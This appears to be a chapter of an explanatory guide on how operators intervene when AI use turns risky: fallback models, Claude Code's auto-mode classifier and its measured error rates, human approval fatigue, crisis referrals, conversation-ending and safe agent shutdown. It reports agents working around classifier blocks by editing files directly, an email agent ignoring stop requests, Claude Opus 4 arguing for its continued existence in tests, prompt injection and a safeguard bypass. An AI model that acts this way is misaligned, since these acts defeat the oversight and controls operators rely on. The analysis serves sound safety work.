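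OpenAI later described a different procedure for GPT-5.6, which it released in July 2026. When a cybersecurity or biology request looked risky, Codex ran an additional automated check while the user waited. The reply continued if it passed; otherwise, the user saw a message that the content couldn't be shown. Codex could also offer to retry the request on GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model that doesn't go through this check. OpenAI says that switching is optional and that Codex won't use this control to change models without telling the user.

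If a user sends many risky requests, OpenAI may temporarily check everything that user sends to the larger GPT-5.6 models, including requests about unrelated subjects. OpenAI wrote these rules for GPT-5.6, and they may not apply to the GPT-6 models that Codex now offers.

OpenAI's API responds more severely to suspicious cybersecurity traffic. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* lists errors and temporary loss of access among the consequences. If a developer hasn't given each end user a separate identifier, one person's activity can lose access for the whole organisation. Switching to another model would at least leave the other users with a working one.

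### One message or the whole conversation

OpenAI routes each message separately, so a false positive affects only one reply, but the router has to recognise every message that needs special care. A question about tall buildings, for instance, looks ordinary unless the router also considers the painful experience the person described earlier. Turley didn't say how much of the earlier conversation the ChatGPT router considered. OpenAI has since announced updates to help ChatGPT notice risk that emerges over time, in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026).

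Claude's approach needs only one detection, because the weaker model stays in place afterwards. It also avoids repeated blocks, since each return to Fable would run the same flagged text through the same classifiers again. But after a single false positive, the weaker model answers all later questions, including those on unrelated subjects.

How long the switch lasts should depend on the reason for it. A person in distress may need the same careful treatment for the rest of the conversation, and a change of manner between replies could be upsetting, so there is a reason to keep the second model in place. OpenAI described doing the opposite. A biology request in the middle of a coding project is much less reason to use a weaker model for the remaining code. Switching only for that request would be better for the user, but the operator would have to keep the flagged text out of Fable's context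 afterwards.

### Whether the second model is safer

In 2025, OpenAI had some evidence that its reasoning model was safer than its fast model. On a test of known jailbreaks, 99.5% of the reasoning model's replies to prompts about non-violent crime were acceptable, compared with 93.4% of the fast model's. On prompts about violence, the figures were 99.9% and 94.8%. The reasoning model was also slightly less sycophantic.

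Those tests measured resistance to people seeking forbidden content, which is a different skill from helping someone in crisis. In the same document, OpenAI acknowledged that it was still developing reliable tests for emotional dependency and distress. It began testing the safety router less than two months later. When it moved distressed users to GPT-5 Instant, it said the model did just as well as the reasoning model, but its release note gave no scores.

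Switching to a newer model isn't always safer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports tests in which simulated users tried to draw the models into harmful conversations about self-harm. The June version of GPT-5.5 Instant violated OpenAI's policy in 3.3% of its messages. Its replacement, the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 9.9%.

OpenAI saw no increase in bad replies about self-harm when it tried the new model with real users. The simulated conversations are deliberately difficult, so the violation rates don't apply to ordinary use. But GPT-5.5 Instant scored only 83.9% before its updates, so a model's score can change a great deal while its name stays the same. An operator who routes people in distress to a particular model has to test it again after every update.

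These scores also come from conversations that each model conducted from the start, whereas a fallback model takes over a conversation that another model has already shaped. If the first model has spent fifty turns encouraging a delusion, the second receives all fifty, with the first model's replies labeled as the assistant's.

Experiments on context editing give some reason to worry that a fallback model could adopt mistakes already in the conversation. In Shnaidman's experiment, small models often stuck with a wrong answer while the pressure for it stayed in the context, and AC3's separate analyser did much worse when it could read the assistant's replies. Neither experiment tested a fallback, but the AC3 result shows that a model can adopt mistakes from a conversation it took no part in.

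A new model may still correct the conversation's tone. Lu and colleagues found that their models' manner depended mostly on the user's latest message, so a better model might respond well despite the history. Factual errors and false beliefs seem harder to correct. Combining a fallback with a context edit might work better than either alone, but the edit could remove details that matter to the user's safety.

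For dangerous requests, a weaker model is safer only if it lacks the relevant ability. Codex's optional substitute, Luna, may not be weak enough. OpenAI treats the August version of Luna in ChatGPT as having High capability in both cybersecurity and biology, the same designation it gave the earlier GPT-5.6 models. OpenAI therefore can't rely on Luna's lower ability alone, though other safeguards still apply after the switch.

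A fallback also can't remove help that the stronger model gave earlier. If Fable has written a research plan that no classifier flagged, Opus can work from it. The classifiers check the whole context on each request, which should make this harder to exploit, but they may miss material whose purpose becomes clear only later.

How much honest users lose depends on their task. Opus 5 may summarise the student's toxin paper as well as Fable would. A security team investigating a complex attack could lose much more, since its flagged requests go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic tells Fable users to expect high fallback rates in cybersecurity and advises against using Fable for professional biology research, even after an August 2026 update to the biology classifier. Its help pages describe the second model as less capable but don't include measurements of how much worse its answers are on flagged tasks.

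False positives are most likely in long jobs. An agent that works for hours reads more files and search results than a model in a short chat, so its classifiers have more chances to flag something harmless. Anthropic also says Fable 5 has an advantage over Opus 5 in long biology jobs. A false positive early in one of these jobs could therefore leave the user with the weaker model for most of the work.

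## Blocking an action and handing over to a human

When the danger lies in a single action, such as deleting a folder or emailing a file, an operator can block only that action instead of switching to a fallback model. The agent then looks for another way to do the job, or a person decides what should happen.

Anthropic's Claude Code originally asked users for approval before it ran commands or changed files. Since August 2026, new sessions on most subscription plans have started in auto mode, in which a classifier checks risky actions. The user steps in only when the agent asks or after the classifier has repeatedly blocked actions.

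### The sequence in auto mode

Suppose a developer tells Claude Code to "clean up old branches", and the agent prepares to delete branches (parallel versions of the code) from the team's shared server. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the software takes these steps:

1. It applies any rule the user has written for this kind of action. A rule can allow the action, forbid it or require a prompt.
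2. It lets the agent read files, and edit most files in the working folder, without a check.
3. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier, including the command to delete the branches.
4. If the classifier blocks the command, the agent receives a denial in place of a result and carries on. It might list the branches and ask the developer which ones to remove.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user to approve actions again. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action in the prompt.

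When an unattended run reaches the limit, there is nobody to ask. According to Anthropic's March 2026 engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the software then ends the run. In the current documentation, the software blocks the action but lets the agent keep working, so the limit no longer stops an unattended agent from trying again and again.

A user can lift most blocks by naming the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. For example, "You can force-push" doesn't let the agent overwrite a branch's shared history, because the user hasn't named the branch. An approval normally covers one action. Some blocks stay in place whatever the user types, including the one on sending code or secrets to an outside service.

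The classifier also enforces restrictions that the user states in conversation, such as "don't push". It rereads them from the context at each check, so they can be lost when the context is compacted, as may have happened to Summer Yue's instruction to her email agent. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* recommends a written rule for any restriction that has to last.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to allow an action, and the results because they may contain planted instructions. In Anthropic's tests, adding both made the classifier worse at catching actions that went too far. The AC3 paper reports a similar result when its analyser could read the assistant's replies. The drawback is that the classifier's input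 sometimes doesn't show where a detail came from, such as whether an agent cancelling job abc123 looked up that ID or invented it.

### How often the classifier is wrong

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. The second reasons at more length, but only about actions the first has flagged. Anthropic tested both on 10,000 real tool calls by its staff, 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what a user wanted, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

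| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can clear an action the first stage flagged, but it can't catch anything the first stage let through. It cut wrongful blocks from about 850 to 40 in 10,000 calls, but more than doubled the share of dangerous actions missed. Even at that lower rate (0.4%), a session of 200 calls would have slightly more than a 50% chance of at least one wrongful block. For this reason, a block goes back to the agent instead of ending the session, and the agent usually loses only one attempt.

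The 17% comes from about nine missed actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. This miss rate matters most when an agent keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of passing, at least one of four attempts would get through about half the time. Repeated attempts at the same action probably receive similar verdicts, so the real risk should be lower.

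Outside researchers found much higher error rates on harder cases. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests that were clear about the goal but deliberately vague about its limits. It carried out 81% of the actions that overreached. One reason was that over a third of all the actions that changed something were file edits inside the project, which skip the classifier. Among the actions it did check, the classifier missed 70% of the overreaching ones and blocked 32% of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their figures and Anthropic's to the different workload.

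*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026) used the same requests to test newer versions of three coding agents. Claude Code's checker approved 13 of 24 out-of-bounds actions and blocked 19 of 52 allowed ones. When tested three times on the same 24 out-of-bounds actions, it approved 13, 10 and 16 of them. Codex's checker approved 78 of 84 out-of-bounds actions, and the checker in Qwen Code, a Chinese coding agent, approved 28 of 35.

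Most of the errors behind these rates had an understandable cause. Of the 143 out-of-bounds actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in any tool result, so a human reviewer with the same information would also have had to guess. For example, one request asked for the deletion of old experiment files, but the benchmark's answer key allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files.

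When Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating the limits, the share of the same actions that Claude Code's checker missed fell from 67% to 8%, and wrongful blocks fell from 42% to 2%. In 384 new runs with the limits stated, the agents proposed no out-of-bounds actions. These results are a best case, because the researchers took the limits from the answer key, and real users would forget some. They still suggest that asking about limits once at the start of a job can prevent many doubtful approvals later.

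A stronger checking model was no substitute. When the researchers switched Claude Code's checker to Claude Opus 5.5, misses fell to one in 24, but only because the new model refused the second-stage check and the software treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 allowed actions, wrongful blocks rose from 23 to 134.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a better result for prompt injection. Trajectory Labs, a firm Anthropic hired, made 720 attempts to hijack Claude models running in auto mode, and none succeeded. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Claude models with no permission checks, so almost all of the resistance came from the models themselves rather than from auto mode.

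### Why people approve dangerous commands

Anthropic defends auto mode by comparing it with human approval, which turns out to be a weak safeguard. The company paid 1,053 professional testers to work in a coding environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

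The classifier blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people blocked only six that the classifier allowed. By subtraction, people and the classifier both allowed 110. Adding a human check to the classifier would therefore have raised the share of blocked commands by less than one percentage point.

People also blocked fewer of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests because nearly all of them are harmless. Part of the drop might be because testers who got through many prompts were hasty from the start.

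Anthropic makes the product that won this comparison. The testers had none of their own work at risk, and a developer guarding a real database might read more carefully. The published results also omit how many harmless commands each side blocked. Anthropic has other evidence, including a retest by Apollo Research and a comparison of flagged sessions from real use. Despite these limitations, the size of the gap makes it hard to believe that careful human review is the norm.

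For many people, the realistic alternative to an imperfect classifier is no check at all. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and 62% have at some point either used the mode that skips checks or told the software to stop asking about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with checks switched off.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as a limited resource and compares two imaginary guards for a coding agent. One sends its reviewer five approval requests, and the other sends hundreds. The second appears to provide more oversight, but after 300 harmless requests its reviewer will approve a malicious one out of habit. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds that repeated approvals may reflect tiredness or delivery pressure rather than growing trust. If so, software that widens an agent's permissions because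 the user keeps clicking "yes" may give the agent more freedom than the user trusts it with.

Fatigue can't explain everything, though. Even at the start of a session, the testers approved about five in six dangerous commands. The prompts are also often hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them the user had approved everything automatically, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in that file.

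### Questions people can answer

The same users approve 97% of single prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. These rates don't directly measure attention, since most single commands deserve approval and a user may reject a plan over a matter of taste. But the difference suggests that people engage when they're asked about something they know. Developers can judge a plan by whether it matches what they want, but to judge a command they have to predict what a line of code will do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that plans and previews of file changes give people the most to judge, yet most approval prompts in real products show one raw command.

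Better approval prompts can help. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Misled by instructions hidden in a supplier's note, the agent copies the raw invoices into report.csv and then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are acceptable, and nothing in the request shows that the file contains the raw invoices.

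Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, using one of four interfaces.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The exact action, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
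| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last step, stating the consequence, also seems to help, but the difference is small enough to be chance. Even with the best prompt, reviewers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, in a test where they had only 12 requests to read and half were unsafe. They also took twice as long as with the simplest prompt. An operator can ask reviewers for that much attention a few times a day, but not for every command.

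A correct warning doesn't guarantee a correct decision either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day, in sessions averaging about 11 minutes. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the task, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked these seven 60% of the time. In another group, a model handled the routine actions and passed all seven to the user, and people still approved them 46% of the time.

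A third group wrote standing rules in advance and did worst, blocking about 40%. They had chosen "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions case by case. Some approvals may have been sensible, since almost everyone was happy for the assistant to phone the airport to confirm a flight. But the prompts described each action without relating it to the task, so people had to notice that nobody had asked for the action.

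Engineers who use auto mode tend to keep a few consequential decisions for themselves. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed several of them for Anthropic's website. One returns to manual approval when working on live infrastructure, and two others check messages to colleagues before the agent sends them. Anthropic chose to feature these satisfied customers, but their practice makes sense because such decisions are rare enough to get proper attention and depend on information unavailable to a classifier, such as how a colleague will take a message. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

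### What a handoff should contain

A good handoff tells the person the state of the task, why the agent has stopped, what the options are, how long there is to decide, and what will happen if nobody answers. In the example of the old branches, it might look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| State of the task | The agent has found 14 old branches on the shared server and has deleted none of them. |
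| Reason | You asked it to "clean up old branches". Nine of these belong to colleagues, and there is no backup. |
| Options | Delete your five, delete all 14, or delete nothing. |
| Deadline | The agent will wait until 6 p.m. and is working on the documentation in the meantime. |
| Default | If nobody answers, it will leave every branch in place. |

The account of the task should come from the software's records and not from the agent, which may have misunderstood its own command. In Claude Code, however, the list of blocked actions describes a shell command in Claude's words, and the on-screen notice usually gives only "Blocked by classifier" as the reason. The developer has to find the exact command in the conversation. The options should also show what the user can undo later, as *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends for permission prompts.

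Blocking an action is a safe default when a delay does little harm. Claude Code has a mode for automated jobs that denies any action it would otherwise ask a person to approve. But Wang and colleagues' trading agent could lose money if it stopped halfway through a trade. An operator therefore has to choose the default for each kind of task in advance.

A handoff can still fail after the person answers. If the agent changes a command after the user approves it, the approval no longer applies, and Hossain and colleagues recommend checking again. A refusal can also fail, because agents look for another way to do what was refused. Ji and colleagues saw agents edit files directly when the expected command wasn't available, which achieved the same result without going through the classifier. The user therefore needs to refuse the outcome ("don't remove colleagues' branches") as well as the command.

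### When the person is at risk

When someone talking to a model is in danger, the operator can direct that person to human help. In the mildest version, the model suggests a crisis line and the person decides whether to call. This requires no judgment by the company's staff and reveals nothing to anyone, but a person in crisis may not call.

OpenAI has gone further with an optional ChatGPT feature. *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* describes how a user nominates an adult, who has to accept. IT Brief New Zealand reports that if automated systems detect a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may alert the contact and suggests ways for the user to start the conversation themselves. A trained team then reviews the case, aiming to do so in under an hour, and decides whether to send the alert. The alert says that self-harm came up in a worrying way and encourages the contact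 to check in, but includes no transcript.

The user hears about the alert before anyone else, and the human review should catch some false positives. Leaving out the transcript protects the user's privacy but gives the contact little information. An hour is also a long time for someone in immediate danger, and OpenAI says the feature is not an emergency service.

OpenAI has stronger safeguards for teenagers. If a parent has linked their account to their child's, OpenAI's systems and reviewers may alert the parent to signs of serious self-harm. OpenAI says it will share only what parents or emergency responders need to protect the child. Its 2025 overview of these measures gives no figures on how many alerts it sends, how many turn out to be justified or what happens afterwards. People outside the company need those figures to judge whether the thresholds for alerts are right.

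According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, the company contacts the police when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible" risk of violence against others. To answer a police request, however, it requires valid legal process or a good-faith belief that someone faces death or serious injury (OpenAI, 2026).

The current threshold follows a failure to alert the police before a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. In June 2025, an automated system flagged the future shooter's ChatGPT account. Human reviewers examined the account and OpenAI banned it, but didn't contact the police. The company told the Canadian government that it had seen no credible and imminent planning that would justify doing so. The Next Web (2026) reports that about a dozen employees had read the conversations and that some recommended calling the police, but the company's leadership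 decided against it. The shooter opened a second account, which OpenAI didn't discover until the police had released the shooter's name.

Detection and referral to human reviewers both worked. The handoff failed at the next stage, when managers applied a strict threshold and overruled some of the people who had read the messages. The ban then closed one account without involving anyone who could assess the person. Nobody can know whether a report would have prevented the shooting, or tell from a single case how many similar conversations end without violence.

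After the shooting, OpenAI promised to report credible threats even when the user names no target or time, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats*. OpenAI also said that, under changes it had already made, it would have referred this case to the police, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026). In its published policy, OpenAI now describes the criteria as flexible and says that mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.

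With a lower threshold, the police will also visit more people who were never going to hurt anyone. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), a law journal article in favour of mandatory reporting, treats this as a serious danger because an unexpected police visit can frighten someone and escalate into serious harm. It proposes that experts screen each case before the company reports it, which would reduce the risk but not remove it.

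## Ending a session or withdrawing a model

A stop ends only its target, which can be a single reply, a conversation, an account or a whole model. For example, OpenAI banned the account of the person who later carried out the Tumbler Ridge shooting, but the ban didn't prevent the shooter from opening another.

| What stops | Who decides | What survives | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reply | The user, with a stop button, or a classifier | The conversation, including any text already on the screen | Retry, or send another message |
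| One conversation | The operator's software or, in some Claude products, the model | The account and the user's other conversations | Start a new conversation or, with Claude, edit an earlier message |
| One account | The operator's staff or automated systems | The model and everyone else's access to it | The operator lifts the suspension, often after an appeal |
| One model, for everyone | The company, or a government that orders it | The company's other models and the withdrawn model's weights | The company restores access, sometimes only with a government's permission |

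A user can restart a halted reply in seconds but has to persuade the operator to lift a suspension. They can do almost nothing about a withdrawn model. Mistaken stops further down the table also harm more people.

### Claude's ability to end a conversation

In August 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 a way to end conversations in its chat apps. Its main reason was the model's welfare, according to *Anthropic Gives Claude Power to End Harmful Conversations and Protect ‘Model Welfare’* (Jackson, 2025). Anthropic said it was "highly uncertain" whether language models are conscious or deserve moral consideration. But its models had shown what it called "apparent distress" when users pushed for harmful content, and it considered an exit an easy precaution.

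Claude may end a conversation only as a last resort, after several failed attempts to redirect the user, or when the user asks it to. Jackson's examples of extreme cases are requests for sexual material involving children and for information that would enable large-scale violence. Claude should continue if the subject is merely controversial, or if someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

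Once Claude has ended a conversation, the user can't add to it. They can still start a new one immediately, return to older ones, or edit an earlier message and try again. These options make the feature a weak barrier to jailbreaking, although Jackson suggests it could hamper such attempts. Someone who has sent twenty messages trying to jailbreak the model may be able to edit the last one and keep the other nineteen.

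At least one later model, Mythos 5, can end conversations with abusive users, according to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos*. Claude Code lacked this feature in April 2026, according to *Section 5*, a summary of Anthropic's welfare assessment of an earlier model, Mythos Preview. That model consistently raised the feature's absence in interviews.

Public data on real use of Claude's conversation-ending feature are hard to find. The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users* reports that Claude kept chatting when a reporter tried to trigger the feature. Mehta (2026), in *AI Can Hang Up Now, It Still Takes the Abuse*, ran a larger test on Claude Sonnet 4.6, giving the model a simulated exit tool with instructions paraphrased from Anthropic's policy. Each conversation followed a script of five to eight messages, which continued regardless of the model's replies unless the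 model ended the conversation.

| What the scripted user did | Conversations the model ended |
|---|---|
| Asked to end the chat | 12 of 12 |
| Kept asking for forbidden content | 8 of 16 |
| Sent endless pointless messages | 2 of 8 |
| Was rude but wanted help with a task | 2 of 12 |
| Insulted the model | 0 of 16 |
| Insisted that the model had to obey | 0 of 12 |
| Pleaded with the model out of emotional dependence | 0 of 12 |
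| Expressed serious distress | 0 of 8 |

The policy covers abuse, but the model never left because of insults. It did twice leave people who were rude while seeking ordinary help. When users kept asking for forbidden content, it usually left or refused, but in two of those 16 conversations it provided the information and never used the exit tool. The tool can't prevent harm if the model doesn't recognise that it should refuse.

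Mehta also ran the conversations without the tool to see whether having an exit made the model firmer before it left, and found that it didn't. A judge model rated how appeasing the replies were on a five-point scale, and the scores were 0.47 points higher with the tool under verbal abuse and 0.44 points higher under repeated harmful requests. Both estimates are imprecise, and the average change across all categories could be zero.

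Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports interviews in which Mythos 5 asked to be able to end interactions with abusive users, but described this as a minimal form of control rather than relief from distress. When it had to choose between measures for its own welfare and being more helpful, it chose the welfare measures less often than other recent Claude models did. It was 3.5 times as willing to let another copy of Claude end an abusive conversation as to claim that ability for itself.

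Goldstein and Lederman (2025), in *Claude's Right to Die?*, argue that letting a model end conversations may harm the being this feature is meant to protect. They distinguish the model, which continues to exist whether or not anyone is using it, from an instance, which exists only for one conversation. Instances don't share information, can compete with one another and can behave very differently. They conclude that if either has interests, it is the instance. On their view, an instance survives only while its beliefs and desires continue, so an instance that permanently ends its conversation ends its own life without having been told that it is doing so.

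This argument depends on several disputed claims about consciousness and identity. Goldstein and Lederman also acknowledge that, by this reasoning, users would end an instance whenever they abandoned a chat, and that a saved conversation might be more like dreamless sleep than death if someone later resumed it. Anthropic treats each running instance as a possible subject of moral concern but has not settled where one instance ends and another begins. Mythos 5 ranked preservation at the end of a conversation among its least preferred welfare measures, although it cautioned that its self-reports might be products of training. An operator who takes the objection seriously could store ended conversations so that they could still be resumed.

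### When the user is in distress

People in crisis can be angry, repetitive or fixed on a dangerous subject, so a rule for ending conversations with abusive users could also affect them. The model could then no longer suggest calling a crisis line or a friend. Someone who had just disclosed something painful could also feel rejected. These are good reasons for caution rather than measured harms.

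In all eight crisis conversations in Mehta's test, the user begged the model not to leave, and it stayed. But a model that wrongly left 20% of such conversations would still stay in all eight about one time in six. Mehta also put abuse and distress in separate scripts, while a real person might insult the model for ten messages and mention suicide in only one. Because the users were scripted, the test also can't show how an abrupt ending affects a person.

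Having the model stay in the conversation helps only if its replies are good. Anthropic reports in its system card that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 responded worse than earlier models in some discussions of suicide and self-harm. Changes to the Claude app's system prompt largely fixed this, but developers who write their own system prompts wouldn't automatically get the fix.

An operator also shouldn't treat keeping someone in a conversation as a success in itself. Mehta cites an audit of 1,200 farewells in companion apps, which found that the apps used guilt or other emotional manipulation in 37%. In related experiments, manipulative farewells increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. The exception for people at risk should stop the model from ending the conversation but leave the person free to do so.

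Other stops can affect distressed users too. A classifier may halt a reply to someone describing an overdose and leave half an answer on the screen, and suspending an account can cut off all of a user's conversations at once. The operator can put crisis contacts in the notice that appears after any of these stops, because the notice doesn't require the model to be running.

### Stopping an agent safely

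A stopped chat leaves only text behind, but a stopped agent can leave a job half done. Suppose an agent is paying 200 refunds. For each one, it sends the money and then marks the order as refunded, while a sub-agent (another agent that it started) emails the customers. If the operator kills the main agent during refund 121, several things can go wrong:

- The money has gone out but the order still looks unpaid, so the next run pays the customer twice.
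- The agent has opened a database transaction, a group of changes that must succeed or fail together, and the unfinished transaction locks records that other people need.
- The sub-agent keeps emailing customers about refunds that nobody is paying.
- The agent's notes on disputed orders existed only in its context, and the operator loses them.

Other systems may also depend on the agent. In an example from Wang and colleagues, blocking an agent that oversees risk could disrupt supervision across an entire trading desk.

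The surrounding software has to enforce a stop, because an operator shouldn't rely on the model's cooperation. When Summer Yue told her email agent to stop, her messages were only more text for the model to read, and it kept going. A model might even argue against being stopped. Anthropic reports that in fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 advocated for its continued existence when it faced being taken offline.

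For the refund agent, a safe stop could have five steps:

1. **Refuse new actions.** The software rejects every new tool call and every attempt to start another sub-agent, so refund 122 never begins.
2. **Finish or reverse the current action.** The software asks the payment provider whether refund 121 went through. If it did, the software marks the order as refunded. If not, it cancels the payment and leaves the order unpaid. It also completes or rolls back any open database transaction.
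3. **Revoke credentials.** The operator cancels the keys and permissions of the agent and all its sub-agents. Wang and colleagues recommend tracking which agent delegated work to which, because a restricted agent could otherwise keep acting through a sub-agent.
4. **Save the state.** The software stores the full context and the log of actions, with a list of the refunds that are complete, unpaid or uncertain. As in a handoff, this list should come from the records and not from the agent.
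5. **Notify people.** The software tells the person responsible, and any team waiting for the result, where the job stopped and what they need to check before restarting it.

The second step needs a time limit. If the payment provider doesn't respond, the software should record refund 121 as uncertain and move on, because guessing could mean paying twice or not at all.

This order suits an agent that has made a mistake. If an attacker may be controlling the agent, the operator should revoke its credentials first, even if that leaves some tasks incomplete. A person or a simple cleanup program, with separate credentials, can then deal with the unfinished refund.

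Wang and colleagues would terminate an agent only when milder forms of containment have failed. They propose four:

- The agent continues under closer monitoring, with human checks on risky decisions.
- It finishes its current task but can't make new plans or change its goals until someone has reviewed it.
- It loses some of its tools, or gets versions that can read but not write.
- It moves to an isolated environment, where its tools return realistic responses but have no outside effect.

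Isolation lets the operator see what the agent would have done next. But the agent may report refunds that it paid only in the simulation, so the operator has to keep those reports out of the real accounts.

Wang and colleagues tested their framework on 1,033 scenarios written by a language model. It detected 99.8% of the violations but blocked only 58% of the attempts while they were under way. The researchers did not measure whether the agents' work was left in a usable state. An operator can test this by stopping a test agent partway through a task, such as after it makes a payment but before it records it.

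### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order barred foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its other models stayed available.

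The suspension took more than four and a half hours to reach one user who was checking for it. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026) describes a script that sent Fable 5 a short message about once a minute. The model answered at 9:57 p.m., but at 9:59 the script received an error message recommending Opus 4.8.

A person in a chat could choose another model. An agent in the middle of a job would have lost its model between requests, while its credentials would have remained valid and any programs it had started would have kept running. Anthropic couldn't safely stop these agents because its customers' software controlled most of what the agents did. A developer who builds on a rented model therefore needs a stopping procedure that works when the model suddenly becomes unavailable.

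*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for businesses by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known US use of export controls to regulate a particular frontier model on national security grounds. It advises companies to find every tool that could still call the suspended models, including through an alias, a fallback rule or another provider, and to record when access ended and which model they used instead. Switching models may itself require a review, because a company may have promised its customers certain checks before it makes a change, or a regulator may require them.

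The government's letter didn't explain its security concern in detail. By Anthropic's account, the concern arose from a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic first described these as minor and previously known. It later added that, in one case, the model had also produced code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability.

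Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. It argued that one narrow bypass did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying this standard to the whole industry would essentially halt new releases. The comparison matters because withdrawing Fable 5 would prevent little harm if attackers could get the same help from other models. But this is Anthropic's own account of the evidence, and the company had a strong interest in restoring its models.

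On June 26, the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the export controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 became available worldwide again on July 1, nearly three weeks after the suspension.

Fable 5 returned with a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure doesn't measure protection against other techniques. The classifier also produces more false positives during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic doesn't say how many more.

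The companies and the government had no agreed standard for how serious a bypass must be before they act. Anthropic has begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The current proposal would score a bypass on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it in an attack, and how easily they could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, the technique in the Amazon report would score low on the first measure.

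### Legal duties to provide a stop

Unlike the June directive, which restricted who could use two models, the European Union's AI Act requires a stop function in high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Under Article 14, a human overseer must be able to halt such a system in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. These rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

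If the refund agent fell under Article 14, killing it after it made a payment but before it recorded it probably wouldn't count as stopping it in a "safe state". Most general chatbots don't count as high-risk, so their operators don't have the Article 14 duty. For general-purpose models, the Commission can instead ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model under the Act.

In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down fully, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The state's 2025 law on frontier models requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but doesn't require a shutdown capability. Another California law, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral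 to crisis services. It doesn't specify whether the chatbot should continue the conversation after the referral.

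## Choosing the intervention and avoiding overcorrection

When Anthropic suspended Fable 5, it stopped every dangerous use of the model along with every harmless one. Milder interventions involve the same trade-off on a smaller scale. An operator that does too little lets harm through, while doing too much makes people who did nothing wrong lose time, work or a good answer. A short calculation helps the operator find the balance, even if the numbers are only guesses.

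### Expected loss

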